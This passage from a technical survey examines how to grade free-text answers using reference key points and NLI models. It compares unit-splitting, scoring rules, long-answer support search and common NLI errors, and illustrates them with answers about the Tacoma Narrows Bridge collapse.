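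The choice of unit can change a score greatly. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues split text into question-answer pairs, each linking an action or event to one detail about it. "The man died of measles" becomes "Who died? A man" and "How someone died? From measles". One of their examples is a one-sentence news summary that wrongly gave measles as the cause of a man's death and reported that an inquest had already opened. The source supported 7 of the 12 pairs they list, or 58%. When the same summary was split into claims in the style of FActScore, the source supported 1 of 5, or 20%.

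Smaller units are better for locating mistakes. QASemConsistency produced 6.3 question-answer pairs per sentence, compared with FActScore's 4.1 claims. For 27% of the actions and events, the source supported some pairs but not others, and a larger unit could have combined the two kinds. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether each pair was supported, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.79. These kappas measure agreement on the labels, not on the number of units.

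There is less evidence that smaller units give better total scores. On 37 pairs of summaries, the difference in QASemConsistency scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with people's preferences about which summary was more accurate. On 16 pairs of biographies, the correlation was 0.71 for QASemConsistency and 0.67 for FActScore, but 16 pairs are far too few to tell the methods apart.

In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep units small without losing context by representing a claim as a core fact with qualifiers for things like time, place and cause. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" has one core fact, the population, and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The core fact and each qualifier count as one unit each, so an answer with the wrong year loses one unit out of three instead of the whole claim. A unit repeated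 in the text counts only once.

They tested this on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, for which people had worked out the share of supported facts. TriQua's scores were off by an average of 0.079 to 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the language model. When one wrong qualifier made the whole claim count as wrong, the average error was 0.092 to 0.101. For the bridge, TriQua would probably take "the bridge collapsed" as the core fact and the date and flutter as qualifiers. This split is close to K1 and K3, except that a student would also get a unit for the core fact, which the question gives away.

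### When splitting makes a checker less accurate

Many studies of splitting ask whether it helps a program decide if a whole claim is true. Often it doesn't.

Huang tested seven fact-checking models on claims paired with source documents. All seven were less accurate, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points, when a splitter trained for DecMetrics had divided the claims. When GPT-4 split them, three models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. The best result, 74.7%, came from a model that judged the claims whole. Huang attributes the losses to the rule that a claim passes only if every piece is supported, because a minor piece that is hard to verify can make a true claim fail.

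Liu and colleagues found the same on short claims with the evidence supplied. A large language model had an F1 score of 86.2 when it judged each claim whole and 85.9 when it used TriQua. The gap was wider with a smaller model, which scored 87.6 on whole claims and 83.5 with TriQua. They point out that small pieces might still help when a program has to search for evidence, but that wouldn't apply to grading, where the model answer is already there.

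Lu and colleagues looked for the best size of piece by measuring how confident different checkers were on claims of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 facts. They built the larger claims by repeatedly joining pairs, starting from single facts in biographies. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was most confident on single facts when it had retrieved evidence. A smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident on claims with four facts. So the best size may depend on the checker.

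They then trained a program to decide when to keep splitting, rewarding it whenever the checker's confidence rose. On two- and four-fact claims from Perplexity's biographies, accuracy improved by an average of 12 points over existing splitting prompts. But on four-fact claims from ChatGPT's biographies, accuracy was worse than with any of those prompts. With retrieved evidence it was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the prompts, even though the checker was more confident than with any of them. An examiner therefore shouldn't choose the size of key points based on the NLI model's confidence.

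*Distill and Align Decomposition* compared this method with others in six test settings:

| Method | Average number of pieces | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| *Distill and Align Decomposition* | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore prompt | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| FActScore prompt | 22.9 | 65.5 |

The methods with the fewest and the most pieces did worst, which fits the idea that a checker can have too few pieces as well as too many. With very few pieces, false claims went unnoticed. On long Copilot responses, the method from Lu and colleagues recognised 94% of the supported responses but only 8% of the unsupported ones. The methods also differ in many other ways, including the language model that did the splitting, so the table can't show that eight is a good number of pieces.

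All of these accuracy results come from checking a model's output against evidence. Of the studies here, only Nielsen and Ward's splits reference answers, and it doesn't compare different sizes of unit. Splitting probably does less harm in grading than these results suggest, because one wrong label affects only one point. An examiner can also correct a reference's key points by hand before using them, which nobody can do for thousands of model outputs.

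However, splitting a fact into smaller points can change its weight in the grade, which isn't a concern when a checker only has to accept or reject a claim. If every point counts equally, a fact split into three is worth three times as much. Dividing K1 into the year, the month and the day would give answer B two points for "November 1940", but would also make the date worth three times as much as the cause. A list of acceptable dates from most to least specific, with less credit for the vaguer ones, would give B partial credit without increasing the date's weight.

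A sensible rule is to make each key point the smallest claim that the examiner would credit separately. Two examiners may still write different lists for the same reference, as the annotators of PROPSEGMENT did. They should agree on one list before grading and use it for every system they compare. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the lists instead of the answers.

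## Checking each key point and adding up the score

Once the examiner has settled on a list of key points, grading an answer takes one coverage check per point and a rule for turning the results into a mark. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MinosEval*, use about the simplest rule there is, an average. A small NLI classifier runs the coverage check on each point. They subtract the contradiction probability from the entailment probability, as Cong and colleagues did for whole answers, and then take the mean over all n points:

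score = (1/n) × Σ [Pᵢ(entailment) − Pᵢ(contradiction)]

An answer that clearly entails every point scores close to 1, and one that contradicts every point scores close to −1. A point that the answer doesn't mention adds roughly 0.

To test the score, Fan and colleagues collected six language models' answers to each question in two Chinese question sets. Three students and GPT-4o ranked the six answers separately and then agreed on a final order. This order differed from GPT-4o's own ranking in 98% of cases. The table shows the average rank correlation with the final order on the 299 factual questions in one set, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

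| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| NLI on whole texts, answer as premise | 0.22 |
| NLI on whole texts, reference as premise | 0.23 |
| Answer split into facts, small NLI classifier checks each against the reference | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 model scores each answer separately | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 model ranks all six answers at once | 0.49 |
| Key points, language model does the NLI | 0.48 |
| Key points, small NLI classifier | 0.52 |

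Splitting the reference more than doubled the correlation. Splitting had slightly lowered accuracy in the tests on short sentences, but those tests required only a single label. Splitting the answers instead of the reference didn't help. Fan and colleagues suggest that weak answers produce messy facts that interfere with the check, and they point out that the reference needs to be split only once, however many answers there are.

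The method works only for questions with a fairly fixed answer. Two people asked to cheer up a friend who is under pressure could write excellent replies with no point in common, so a good answer need not contain the points in one reference. When Fan and colleagues used key points for every question in the set, factual or not, the correlation fell to 0.30. Their figures imply a correlation of about 0.12 on the non-factual questions alone. For non-factual questions, they have a language model rank the answers directly, using sample answers of different quality as a guide.

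### The bridge answers again

The four key points for the Tacoma Narrows question were the date (K1), the wind speed (K2), flutter as the cause (K3) and the absence of deaths (K4). The scores for individual points below are invented. Each is the point's entailment probability minus its contradiction probability.

| Answer | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | Mean of all four | Mean of K1 and K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
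| A: flutter, 7 November 1940 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.925 |
| B: November 1940 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.065 |
| C: as A, but twelve people killed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.88 | −0.96 | 0.23 | 0.915 |
| D: earthquake, 7 November 1940 | 0.95 | 0.03 | −0.94 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Answer A includes everything the question asked for but gets less than half marks, because K2 and K4 count as much as K1 and K3, the points that matter. Averaging only K1 and K3 fixes this but raises C to 0.915, almost level with A, because only the K4 score reflects the invented deaths.

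B and D score nearly the same on either average, though B is true but vague, while D has the right date and the wrong cause. D's credit for the date and its penalty for the cause cancel out. It is more informative to count the required points an answer covers separately from the points it contradicts anywhere on the list.

The score can be either a sum of entailment probabilities or a count of the points labelled as covered. If the probabilities are well calibrated (so that points rated 0.7 are covered 70% of the time), their sum is the expected number of points covered, which suits comparing systems over many answers. But a probability of 0.5 on a single point reflects the classifier's uncertainty, and half a mark given for that reason is of little use to a student. For individual marks it's better to set a cut-off, preferably using answers that people have marked, and count each point as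 covered or not.

### Five ways of adding up

Here are the marks the bridge answers would get under five rules if the grader labels every point correctly. K1 and K3 are the required points.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All required points covered | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Share of required points covered | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with half credit for "November 1940" | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
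| Weighted share of all points (3 for K1 and K3, 1 for K2 and K4), with the same half credit | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Share of required points with half credit, but 0 if the answer contradicts any point | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last rule puts C below B. Whether that is right depends on what the mark is for. A teacher who wants to know if a student understands flutter would reasonably give C most of the marks, while someone testing a system that writes accident reports probably wouldn't accept twelve invented deaths, however well the answer explained flutter. A milder penalty, such as cutting the mark to a quarter as FactForm does for some false statements, would leave C level with B at 0.25.

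*Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of language models on questions about company filings, combines the first and last rules. An answer is correct only if it covers all the key points and contradicts none of them. Under the instructions, the LLM judge (a language model that marks answers directly) must not penalise extra information, because it can't tell from the key points alone whether that information is supported.

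An NLI classifier has no label for "partly covered", so giving half credit requires checking the answer against a second, vaguer version of the point, as in the lists of dates ordered from most to least specific.

### How errors multiply

So far the labels have all been right. Suppose instead that the grader recognises a covered point with probability 0.93, and that its errors on different points are independent. A complete answer passes the "all points" rule only if the grader recognises every point:

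four points: 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.75

eight points: 0.93⁸ ≈ 0.56

A grader that is right about each point 93% of the time would fail nearly half of the perfect answers to an eight-point question. To pass 95% of them, it would have to be right about each point 99.4% of the time.

The share of points covered doesn't have this problem. A complete answer gets 0.93 on average however many points there are, and the standard deviation falls from about 0.13 with four points to about 0.09 with eight.

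An examiner who needs a pass or fail result could accept seven points out of eight. About 90% of complete answers would then pass. But so would at least 60% of answers missing one point, since they pass whenever the grader recognises the other seven. This is fine if any seven points are good enough, but not if one of the eight is essential, such as a drug dose.

Failing an answer for any contradiction has the same weakness. If the classifier wrongly finds a contradiction on 2% of points, about 15% of flawless answers will fail when there are eight points to check. It seems sensible to have a person read an answer before a single contradiction label reduces its mark to zero.

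The grader's errors are rarely independent. An unusual writing style may cause it to miss several points in the same answer. Fewer complete answers then lose any points than the calculation suggests, but those that do come mostly from people or systems that write in that style, and adding more points to the list won't average out the errors.

### When every point is labelled correctly

Levy, Zesch and colleagues (2013) showed in *Recognizing Partial Textual Entailment* that requiring an answer to express every key point doesn't reproduce teachers' marks, even with perfect labels. They were the only team to enter the pilot task on facets in the 2013 marking contest, where the corpus already had human labels for whether a student had expressed each facet of the reference answer.

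One reference answer was "The main job of muscles is to move bones", and a student wrote "Muscles generate movement in the body." The student's answer expresses the facet linking "muscles" and "move" but not the one linking "move" and "bones". Levy and colleagues marked an answer correct only if it expressed every facet, and compared the results with the teachers' marks. They used human facet labels and two automatic methods to judge which facets an answer expressed. The first automatic method accepted a facet if both its words appeared in the answer. The second also accepted a facet if it passed both a check on related words and a check on grammar.

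| Source of the facet labels | New answers to known questions | New questions | New subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words present | 0.575 | 0.582 | 0.683 |
| Combined automatic method | 0.707 | 0.673 | 0.764 |
| People | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.852 |

The figures are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. The last row shows roughly the best any facet recogniser could do with this list and this rule, and it falls 0.10 to 0.16 short of full agreement with the teachers.

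Levy and colleagues give two reasons. First, teachers sometimes accept an answer that leaves out a minor facet or only implies it, as the contest's organisers had also noticed. Second, the list of facets was imperfect, because the people who built the corpus had kept only some of the facets that a program extracted. An incomplete answer could pass if they had dropped an important facet, and a good answer could fail if they had kept an unimportant one.

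The examiner can correct both of these problems by requiring only the essential points and by comparing the marks with a teacher's before relying on them. Using a better NLI model can't correct either problem.

Recent results from TREC, whose graders use vital and okay nuggets, also suggest that the list deserves more attention than the matching. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) found that fully automatic grading ranked systems much as grading with human-edited nuggets and human matching did. For strict scores, which give no credit for partial support, Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) was 0.887 on vital nuggets and 0.901 on all nuggets. Agreement on single topics was more variable, so the method is safer for comparing systems than for marking one answer.

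*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) compares three kinds of score. The fully manual and fully automatic procedures agreed least on the strict vital score. But when people and the program started from the same nuggets and only the matching differed, they agreed best on that score. The disagreement came mainly from earlier steps, such as writing the nuggets and choosing the vital ones.

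### Do weights help?

It seems natural to give more marks to points that matter more. *Judge Like Human Examiners* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a framework called WIMPE. A language model splits the reference into scoring points and gives each a weight w of 3 (critical), 2 (moderate) or 1 (minor). For each point, it then gives the answer a coverage value m, which is 1 if the point is fully covered, 0.5 if partially covered and 0 otherwise. A separate value p is 1 if the answer contradicts the point and 0 if it doesn't.

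coverage = Σ mᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

conflict = Σ pᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Keeping the coverage and conflict scores separate stops them from cancelling out, as they did for answer D. With the weights in the table of rules, D would score 0.38 for coverage and 0.38 for conflict, while B would score 0.19 for coverage and 0 for conflict.

C is harder to handle. Its conflict score is only 0.125, because K4 has a weight of 1 out of 8. WIMPE uses the same weight for credit and for contradiction, but an answer should get no credit for including K4 and possibly a large penalty for contradicting it. An examiner can solve this by giving each point separate weights for credit and contradiction.

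WIMPE was tested on ten sets of questions with long answers, and its coverage score mostly agreed better with a ranking of the answers than whole-answer scoring did. Coverage also agreed better than conflict on seven of the ten sets. But the weights themselves contributed very little. These are the rank correlations for the three sets on which the paper tries other versions of the coverage score:

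| Version | Financial questions | Meeting summaries | Questions on several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 3, 2 and 1 | 0.545 | 0.582 | 0.338 |
| Equal weights | 0.540 | 0.592 | 0.333 |
| Random weights | 0.526 | 0.546 | 0.328 |
| Partial coverage counted as full | 0.482 | 0.554 | 0.249 |

The paper concludes that modelling importance is necessary, but these results give little support for that. Equal weights did slightly better on one set and at most 0.005 worse on the other two. Distinguishing partial from full coverage made a bigger difference on all three.

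The ranking used for comparison also came mostly from GPT-4o, the model that wrote the scoring points and judged the coverage. Each comparison involved only three answers, chosen to be far apart in quality. Two doctoral students checked a sample and agreed with over 85% of the rankings, so the rankings aren't arbitrary. But the correlations are probably partly due to using the same model for both ranking and scoring.

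Partial credit can go wrong too. In one example, the reference describes a hotel as one block from Duval Street, and the model answer puts it two blocks away. The answer got half credit for that point, just as it did for another point that was vague. Half credit is reasonable for an incomplete point, but a wrong distance should count as a contradiction.

Equal weights on a short list of required points are probably enough for most grading. Unequal weights are worth using when the examiner can justify them, for instance because an exam already assigns three marks to the cause and one to the date.

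### Finding the support in a long answer

An answer of several pages is often too long to give to the NLI model whole. Many small classifiers accept only about 512 tokens, including the key point, and any text beyond that is cut off. Even when a long answer fits, the model has to find one relevant sentence among dozens. The grader therefore needs to find the relevant passage in a long answer before it checks the key point.

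Checking every possible passage is out of the question if support can come from several sentences. An answer with 20 sentences has more than a million possible combinations of them. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, narrow the search in stages:

1. Split the answer into facts that make sense on their own.
2. For each reference fact, pick the answer's facts with the most similar wording.
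3. Ask a language model whether one of them entails the reference fact, or whether a small group of them does so jointly.
4. If not, pick new candidates by similarity of meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text is about), and ask again.
5. Count the reference fact as missing if this also fails.

The final score is the share of reference facts entailed by at least one fact or group of facts in the answer. Three candidates were enough in nearly all cases.

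Similarity can only suggest sentences that might entail the reference fact. If the fact is that Christopher Nolan directed the 2010 film *Inception*, the search may return "Tenet was directed by Nolan", which is close in wording and topic but doesn't entail that fact. An answer like the one about the twisting deck gives the cause of the collapse only across two sentences, so it gets credit for that point only if they are checked together.

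Ardestani and colleagues compared LongRecall with word matching and with a single prompt that gave a language model the complete lists of facts from the answer and the reference. Questions in QAMPARI and RoMQA have lists as answers, such as film directors with a supporting sentence for each. ExpertQA has paragraph-length answers to specialists' questions. The figures are F1 scores for deciding whether a fact in the answer matches a fact in the reference.

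| Method | QAMPARI | RoMQA | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Single prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| LongRecall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| LongRecall, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

With the single prompt, Gemini often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to anything in the answer. A current model would probably make this mistake less often. The results are much weaker on ExpertQA, whose answers look most like essays.

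Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, supplied the correct labels for this test. This is a fairly small concern because it agreed well with the majority of human annotators on a sample (kappas of 0.87 and 0.82). A larger concern is that the test cases came only from pairs that at least one method had matched, so the scores don't account for support that every method missed.

Ardestani and colleagues also examined 50 difficult cases from each dataset to see which step had failed. The search missed the right passage in only 2% to 4% of them. The entailment step failed more often. Gemini accepted a wrong match in 28% of cases, often one that lacked a date or technical detail. Qwen accepted a wrong match in 6% to 14% and rejected a good one in another 4% to 12%. An examiner with limited time should therefore improve the entailment check before the search.

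LongRecall measures only coverage, and it stops searching once it finds support for a fact. A student who gives two different dates for the collapse would still get the point. To catch this, the grader should keep searching after it finds support and combine every passage on the same matter into one premise, in their original order. Including the sentences before and after each passage also helps clarify what words such as "this" refer to.

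A cruder method is to cut the answer into overlapping pieces, check the point against each and keep the highest entailment probability. It's easy to program, but longer answers would get higher marks just for being longer, because each extra piece is another chance of a false match. If the classifier wrongly finds entailment in 1% of irrelevant pieces, an answer with 20 such pieces has an 18% chance of getting credit for a point it doesn't make.

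### Checking the claims that the answer adds

Checking key points catches a false statement only if it conflicts with one of them. To find other false statements, the grader also has to split the model answer into claims and run the addition check on each one. Precision is the share of these claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of key points that the answer covers.

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, calculate both for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. A language model extracts claims from the answer and the reference and checks each set against the other text. If P is precision and R is recall, the usual way to combine them is

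F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

where β sets how much more recall counts than precision. F1 (β = 1) treats them equally and F2 (β = 2) favours recall.

Two annotators compared 280 pairs of answers and recorded which they preferred and by how much. RAGChecker's overall score had a correlation of 0.62 with their preferences, compared with 0.48 for the best competing measure. The correlation between the two annotators was 0.70.

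RAGChecker treats all claims alike. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) instead presents DeCE, a method designed for legal questions, in which lawyers divide the reference into required information and helpful extras. DeCE calculates recall from the required part only and precision from the whole reference, so citing an optional court case doesn't raise an answer's recall or lower its precision. In the paper's example, a question about medical malpractice in Minnesota, the reference supports four of the answer's six claims and the answer meets three of four requirements. Its precision is therefore 0.67, its recall 0.75 and its F2 0.73.

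On 100 answers, DeCE's F2 had a correlation of 0.78 with an F2 calculated from legal experts' judgements. The correlation was 0.38 for RAGChecker and 0.35 for an LLM judge that gave one overall mark. The gap is large but probably overstates DeCE's advantage, because the experts' F2 was also built from separate judgements of required points and supported claims. Yu and colleagues also chose F2, which gives recall more weight than precision, partly because DeCE had agreed with the experts better on recall (0.80) than on precision (0.69). Only one expert judged each answer, so it isn't known how well two experts would have agreed.

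An answer can be truthful and still have low precision against a reference. Legal questions often have several valid authorities, and a correct citation counts as unsupported if the reference lacks it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best overall marks of the five models that DeCE graded, but its median precision was only about 0.42.

RAGChecker's results show how large this effect can be. When GPT-4 answered using the better of two search systems, the reference failed to support 38% of its claims. The retrieved documents supported most of those, leaving only about 6% of all its claims with no support in either. The documents could be wrong or irrelevant, but GPT-4 invented far less than its precision score suggests.

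The bridge answers have the same problem. The table includes the earlier variant of answer A that adds the true detail that a dog died. Recall here uses K1 and K3, and precision uses the full original reference.

| Answer | Claims supported | Required points covered | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A plus the dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| B | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
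| C | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| D | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The true detail about the dog lowers precision exactly as much as the invented claim of twelve deaths. Padding makes this problem worse, because a false claim lowers precision less when the answer also contains many true ones. Just adding the wind speed to C would raise its precision from 0.67 to 0.75.

Counting contradicted claims separately from unsupported ones avoids both problems. The claim about the dog is only unsupported, while the claim about the deaths contradicts the reference. Padding an answer doesn't change its number of contradictions. On the mark sheet, C would then have two out of two required points and one contradiction, with the words "killing twelve people" quoted beside it.

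## Mistakes that come from the NLI model itself

The mark sheet for answer C is right only if the NLI model labels every key point correctly. The model sometimes makes mistakes even when each key point is clear and makes only one claim. Many of these mistakes follow known patterns, so an examiner can test for them before grading real answers.

### Shortcuts learned from the training data

The crowdworkers behind SNLI wrote three hypotheses for each image caption: one that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. An easy way to write a false one is to deny something or say that the people are sleeping. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that 93% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 84% of those containing "sleeping". They also trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone.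 It chose the right label 72% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing. When language models wrote the hypotheses from the same instructions, the figure rose to between 86% and 96%.

A model trained on such data can learn to guess the label without using the premise properly. K4, "No person died in the collapse of the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge", is at risk of this error because 93% of the SNLI hypotheses containing "No" were contradictions. An answer that doesn't mention deaths should be neutral on K4, but the word "No" might push the label towards contradiction. Rewording K4 as "Everyone survived" may not help, since "Everyone" was just as strong a sign of contradiction in the hypotheses written by Llama 2.

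To test for this, the examiner can run every key point against "I don't know" and against good answers to unrelated questions. All the labels should be neutral. If a key point gets another label, its wording is probably the cause.

NLI models can also rely too much on shared words. "The collapse caused aeroelastic flutter" has almost the same words as K3 but reverses cause and effect. Researchers built the HANS test set in 2019 to detect models that wrongly label such pairs as entailment. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tried to predict SNLI labels from word overlap alone. They ranked the hypotheses for 100 premises by overlap and got 39% of the labels right, so overlap is a much weaker clue there than the wording of the hypothesis. They also found that a fine-tuned NLI model did considerably worse on SNLI examples without give-away wording than on those with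 it.

Larger models also use shortcuts. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models use word frequency as a clue to entailment, and that fine-tuning them on NLI data makes them rely on frequency more. A grader might therefore mark key points in everyday words as entailed slightly too often, and key points full of technical terms too rarely.

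### Negation

A single "not" can reverse a label while changing almost none of the words. The model has to determine whether the two texts describe the same event and, if so, whether they agree on whether it happened. "John did not visit Paris" contradicts "John visited Paris" but leaves open whether he visited Rome.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested seven open models on short sentences like these. Qwen3-8B, one of the best, was right 99% of the time even when the premise included two irrelevant events. But four of the seven models scored below 60% when the events didn't match.

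Ordinary sentences were harder. The researchers tested the models on 155 groups of four sentence pairs from MNLI, a standard NLI dataset. Each group covered every combination of affirmative and negative sentences. Qwen3-8B labelled 80% of the pairs correctly, but got all four right in only 55% of the groups. Phi-4 Mini, a smaller model, did so in 18%. The study doesn't cover sentences such as "No person died", where the negation is in the subject.

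Stronger models handle negation better. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored above 90% overall mostly handled it well, although GPT-4o fell to chance or below on some patterns when it had no worked examples. Negation is therefore mainly a concern with the small models used to keep grading cheap. The groups of four are a good test for any model. The examiner writes an affirmative and a negative version of both the answer and the key point, then checks all four combinations.

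### Numbers, dates and units

A model that goes by general meaning treats "forty miles an hour" and "fourteen miles an hour" as similar. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) measured how often language models detect changes to numbers. They changed the numbers in true claims from fact-checking sites and asked the models to check the claims against written evidence. Some changes kept the claim true, such as writing "twelve" for "12", and others made it false. The table gives the share of correct verdicts when the prompt included no worked examples.

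| Change to a true claim | Correct verdict | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | true | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| Same number in words | true | 77% | 80% | 93% |
| Range that includes the number | true | 73% | 44% | 80% |
| Different number in words | false | 86% | 84% | 57% |
| Wrong approximate number | false | 94% | 95% | 68% |
| Minus sign added to a percentage | false | 33% | 55% | 25% |

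These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the evidence was longer than a typical exam answer, so a current model should do better at grading. But a model can also be too strict. In the table, Gemini rejected more than half of the true claims that gave a correct range, so a student who wrote "between 35 and 45 miles an hour" could lose a point.

Aarnes and Setty also tried adding examples of altered claims to the prompt. With reasoning mode on, Gemini then caught 87% of the claims altered to give a different number written in words, up from 83%, but it accepted only 63% of the unaltered true claims, down from 72%.

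Small errors are harder to catch. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system for checking financial statements and reports that the system detected only 71% of 50 false figures that were within 5% of the true value. Using fixed tolerances caught 89% of these figures but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

Units add another step, because the model has to recognise that 40 miles an hour is about 64 kilometres an hour, not 40. According to *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), models handle the number and the unit with separate rules of thumb. Dates can be ambiguous even to people, because "11/7/1940" means 7 November in American notation, which is the right day for the bridge, but 11 July in British notation.

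It's safer to have a program extract the numbers, convert the units and compare the values within a tolerance the examiner chooses. The NLI model then only has to check whether the number describes the right thing. To test a grader without such a program, the examiner can give it separate answers with one digit changed, with the unit changed, and with the correct number written in words.

### Too little knowledge, or too much

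A grader that treats "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" as different conditions can reject a correct answer. Balamurali and Cheng found that the best graders they tested, including GPT-4o, matched human judgments on more than 90% of answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but on only 65% to 74% of answers to medical exam questions. Specialist vocabulary is a likely reason, though the exam questions are also long and complicated.

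The examiner can test for this by running each technical key point against a correct answer that avoids the technical term. If the answer fails, adding a definition to the premise may help, as long as the definition doesn't contain the key point. The definition "Aeroelastic flutter is a self-reinforcing vibration driven by the wind" is safe because it doesn't say what destroyed the bridge.

A model whose training data covered the bridge may make the opposite error and give a student credit for facts the student never stated. A good test is an answer such as "It fell on the date and for the reason that every textbook gives", which the model should label neutral on both K1 and K3.

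An NLI model can also accept plausible falsehoods. In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a small NLI model meant to detect unsupported answers missed fluent inventions like "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama" and wrongly flagged correct answers of one or two words.

### Hedged answers and lists of candidates

Neither "It may have been flutter" nor "It was flutter or an earthquake" entails that flutter caused the collapse, so the correct label for K3 is neutral in both cases. An examiner who wants to give a cautious student some credit can add a weaker version of the point, such as "Flutter may have caused the collapse".

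The NLI model may also react to hedging words. In one dataset that Proebsting and Poliak generated with language models, 98% of the hypotheses containing "may" or "could" were neutral, as were 86% of those containing "or". This matters most in the addition check, where the student's words are the hypothesis. If the reference says that flutter may have been the cause, a student who repeats this should pass, but "may" could make a neutral label more likely. Hedged language such as "may" and "could potentially" accounted for 52% of the false alarms in *FinGround*, although this figure doesn't measure how often hedged statements are misjudged.

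A list of candidates without "or" is more dangerous, because it can pass the coverage check, as a list of several dates can. The examiner should make three versions of a correct answer, one with "possibly", one with "or" and one that asserts two different causes. The first two should be neutral on K3. If the third passes, the grader needs a separate rule for such lists, like the one in FactForm.

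### When the two texts describe different things

In one SNLI example, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road." All five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction, which makes sense only if both sentences describe the same scene. Otherwise both could be true, and the label should be neutral.

Most large NLI datasets tell annotators to assume that the two texts describe the same situation. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built a test called RefNLI to see what happens when the texts don't. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets and searched Wikipedia for related sentences, excluding the page that was actually relevant to the claim. They then hand-labelled 1,143 pairs chosen at random from those that an existing NLI model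 had labelled entailment or contradiction.

Of these 1,143 pairs, 905 were neutral, 66 were contradictions, 37 were entailments and 135 were ambiguous. One ambiguous pair matched the claim that Sabbir Khan made his debut as a director in 2001 with a Wikipedia sentence saying that "he" made his debut as a director in 2009. The NLI model labelled the pair a contradiction, although the sentence didn't identify "he".

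According to the abstract, both fine-tuned models and prompted language models were wrong in over 80% of their contradiction predictions and over 50% of their entailment predictions. This doesn't mean that they mislabel 80% of unrelated pairs. The last column below shows how many of the neutral pairs each model recognised, which is closer to that measure.

| Model | Contradiction predictions that were wrong | Entailment predictions that were wrong | Neutral pairs recognised |
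|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, trained on five NLI datasets | 84% | 74% | 54% |
| T5-large, trained on MNLI only | 89% | 37% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with eight examples | 63% | 43% | 90% |

Gemini was the only prompted language model in the main results, and it did clearly better than the abstract suggests. The pairs were unusually hard, because another NLI model had already labelled every one of them as entailment or contradiction. With only 66 real contradictions, even a modest number of false alarms outnumbers the correct predictions of contradiction. Still, the fine-tuned model mislabelled nearly half of the neutral pairs.

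The researchers then removed training pairs that were labelled entailment or contradiction but had few words in common, since those labels probably depended on the assumption. The retrained model recognised 69% of the neutral pairs, up from 54%, but about 80% of its contradiction predictions were still wrong.

This should be less common in grading than in fact-checking, because both texts answer the same question, but it can still happen when the question is ambiguous or the answer includes a comparison. Suppose a student adds that the Tay Bridge in Scotland fell in a storm in 1879, killing everyone on the train crossing it. The grader might take this as contradicting K1 and K4. The risk is greater if the grader splits the answer into pieces and one piece is only "It fell in 1879". Using full names in the key points and the rewritten answer helps. The examiner can test for this error by running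 the key points against a true statement about a similar event, which should be neutral on all of them.

### NLI and small changes of meaning

Despite these faults, NLI can be much better than older measures at detecting a changed fact. Chen and Eger, in *MENLI* (2023), compared it with measures of general similarity, mostly for machine translation. For each reference, they prepared a paraphrase and a near copy containing an error. A good measure should score the paraphrase higher. In one reference, trade had grown to "more than $100 billion a year". The paraphrase had "one hundred billion dollars", and the near copy had "$814 billion".

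When the errors affected meaning, two NLI-based measures scored the paraphrase higher than the false copy 92% of the time. NLI was above 90% on changed names, numbers, pronouns and negations. The best of the other measures scored the paraphrase higher 80% of the time, and BERTScore, which compares words by their embeddings, did so 61% of the time. A false copy of a sentence is about the same things as the original, so its embeddings are similar.

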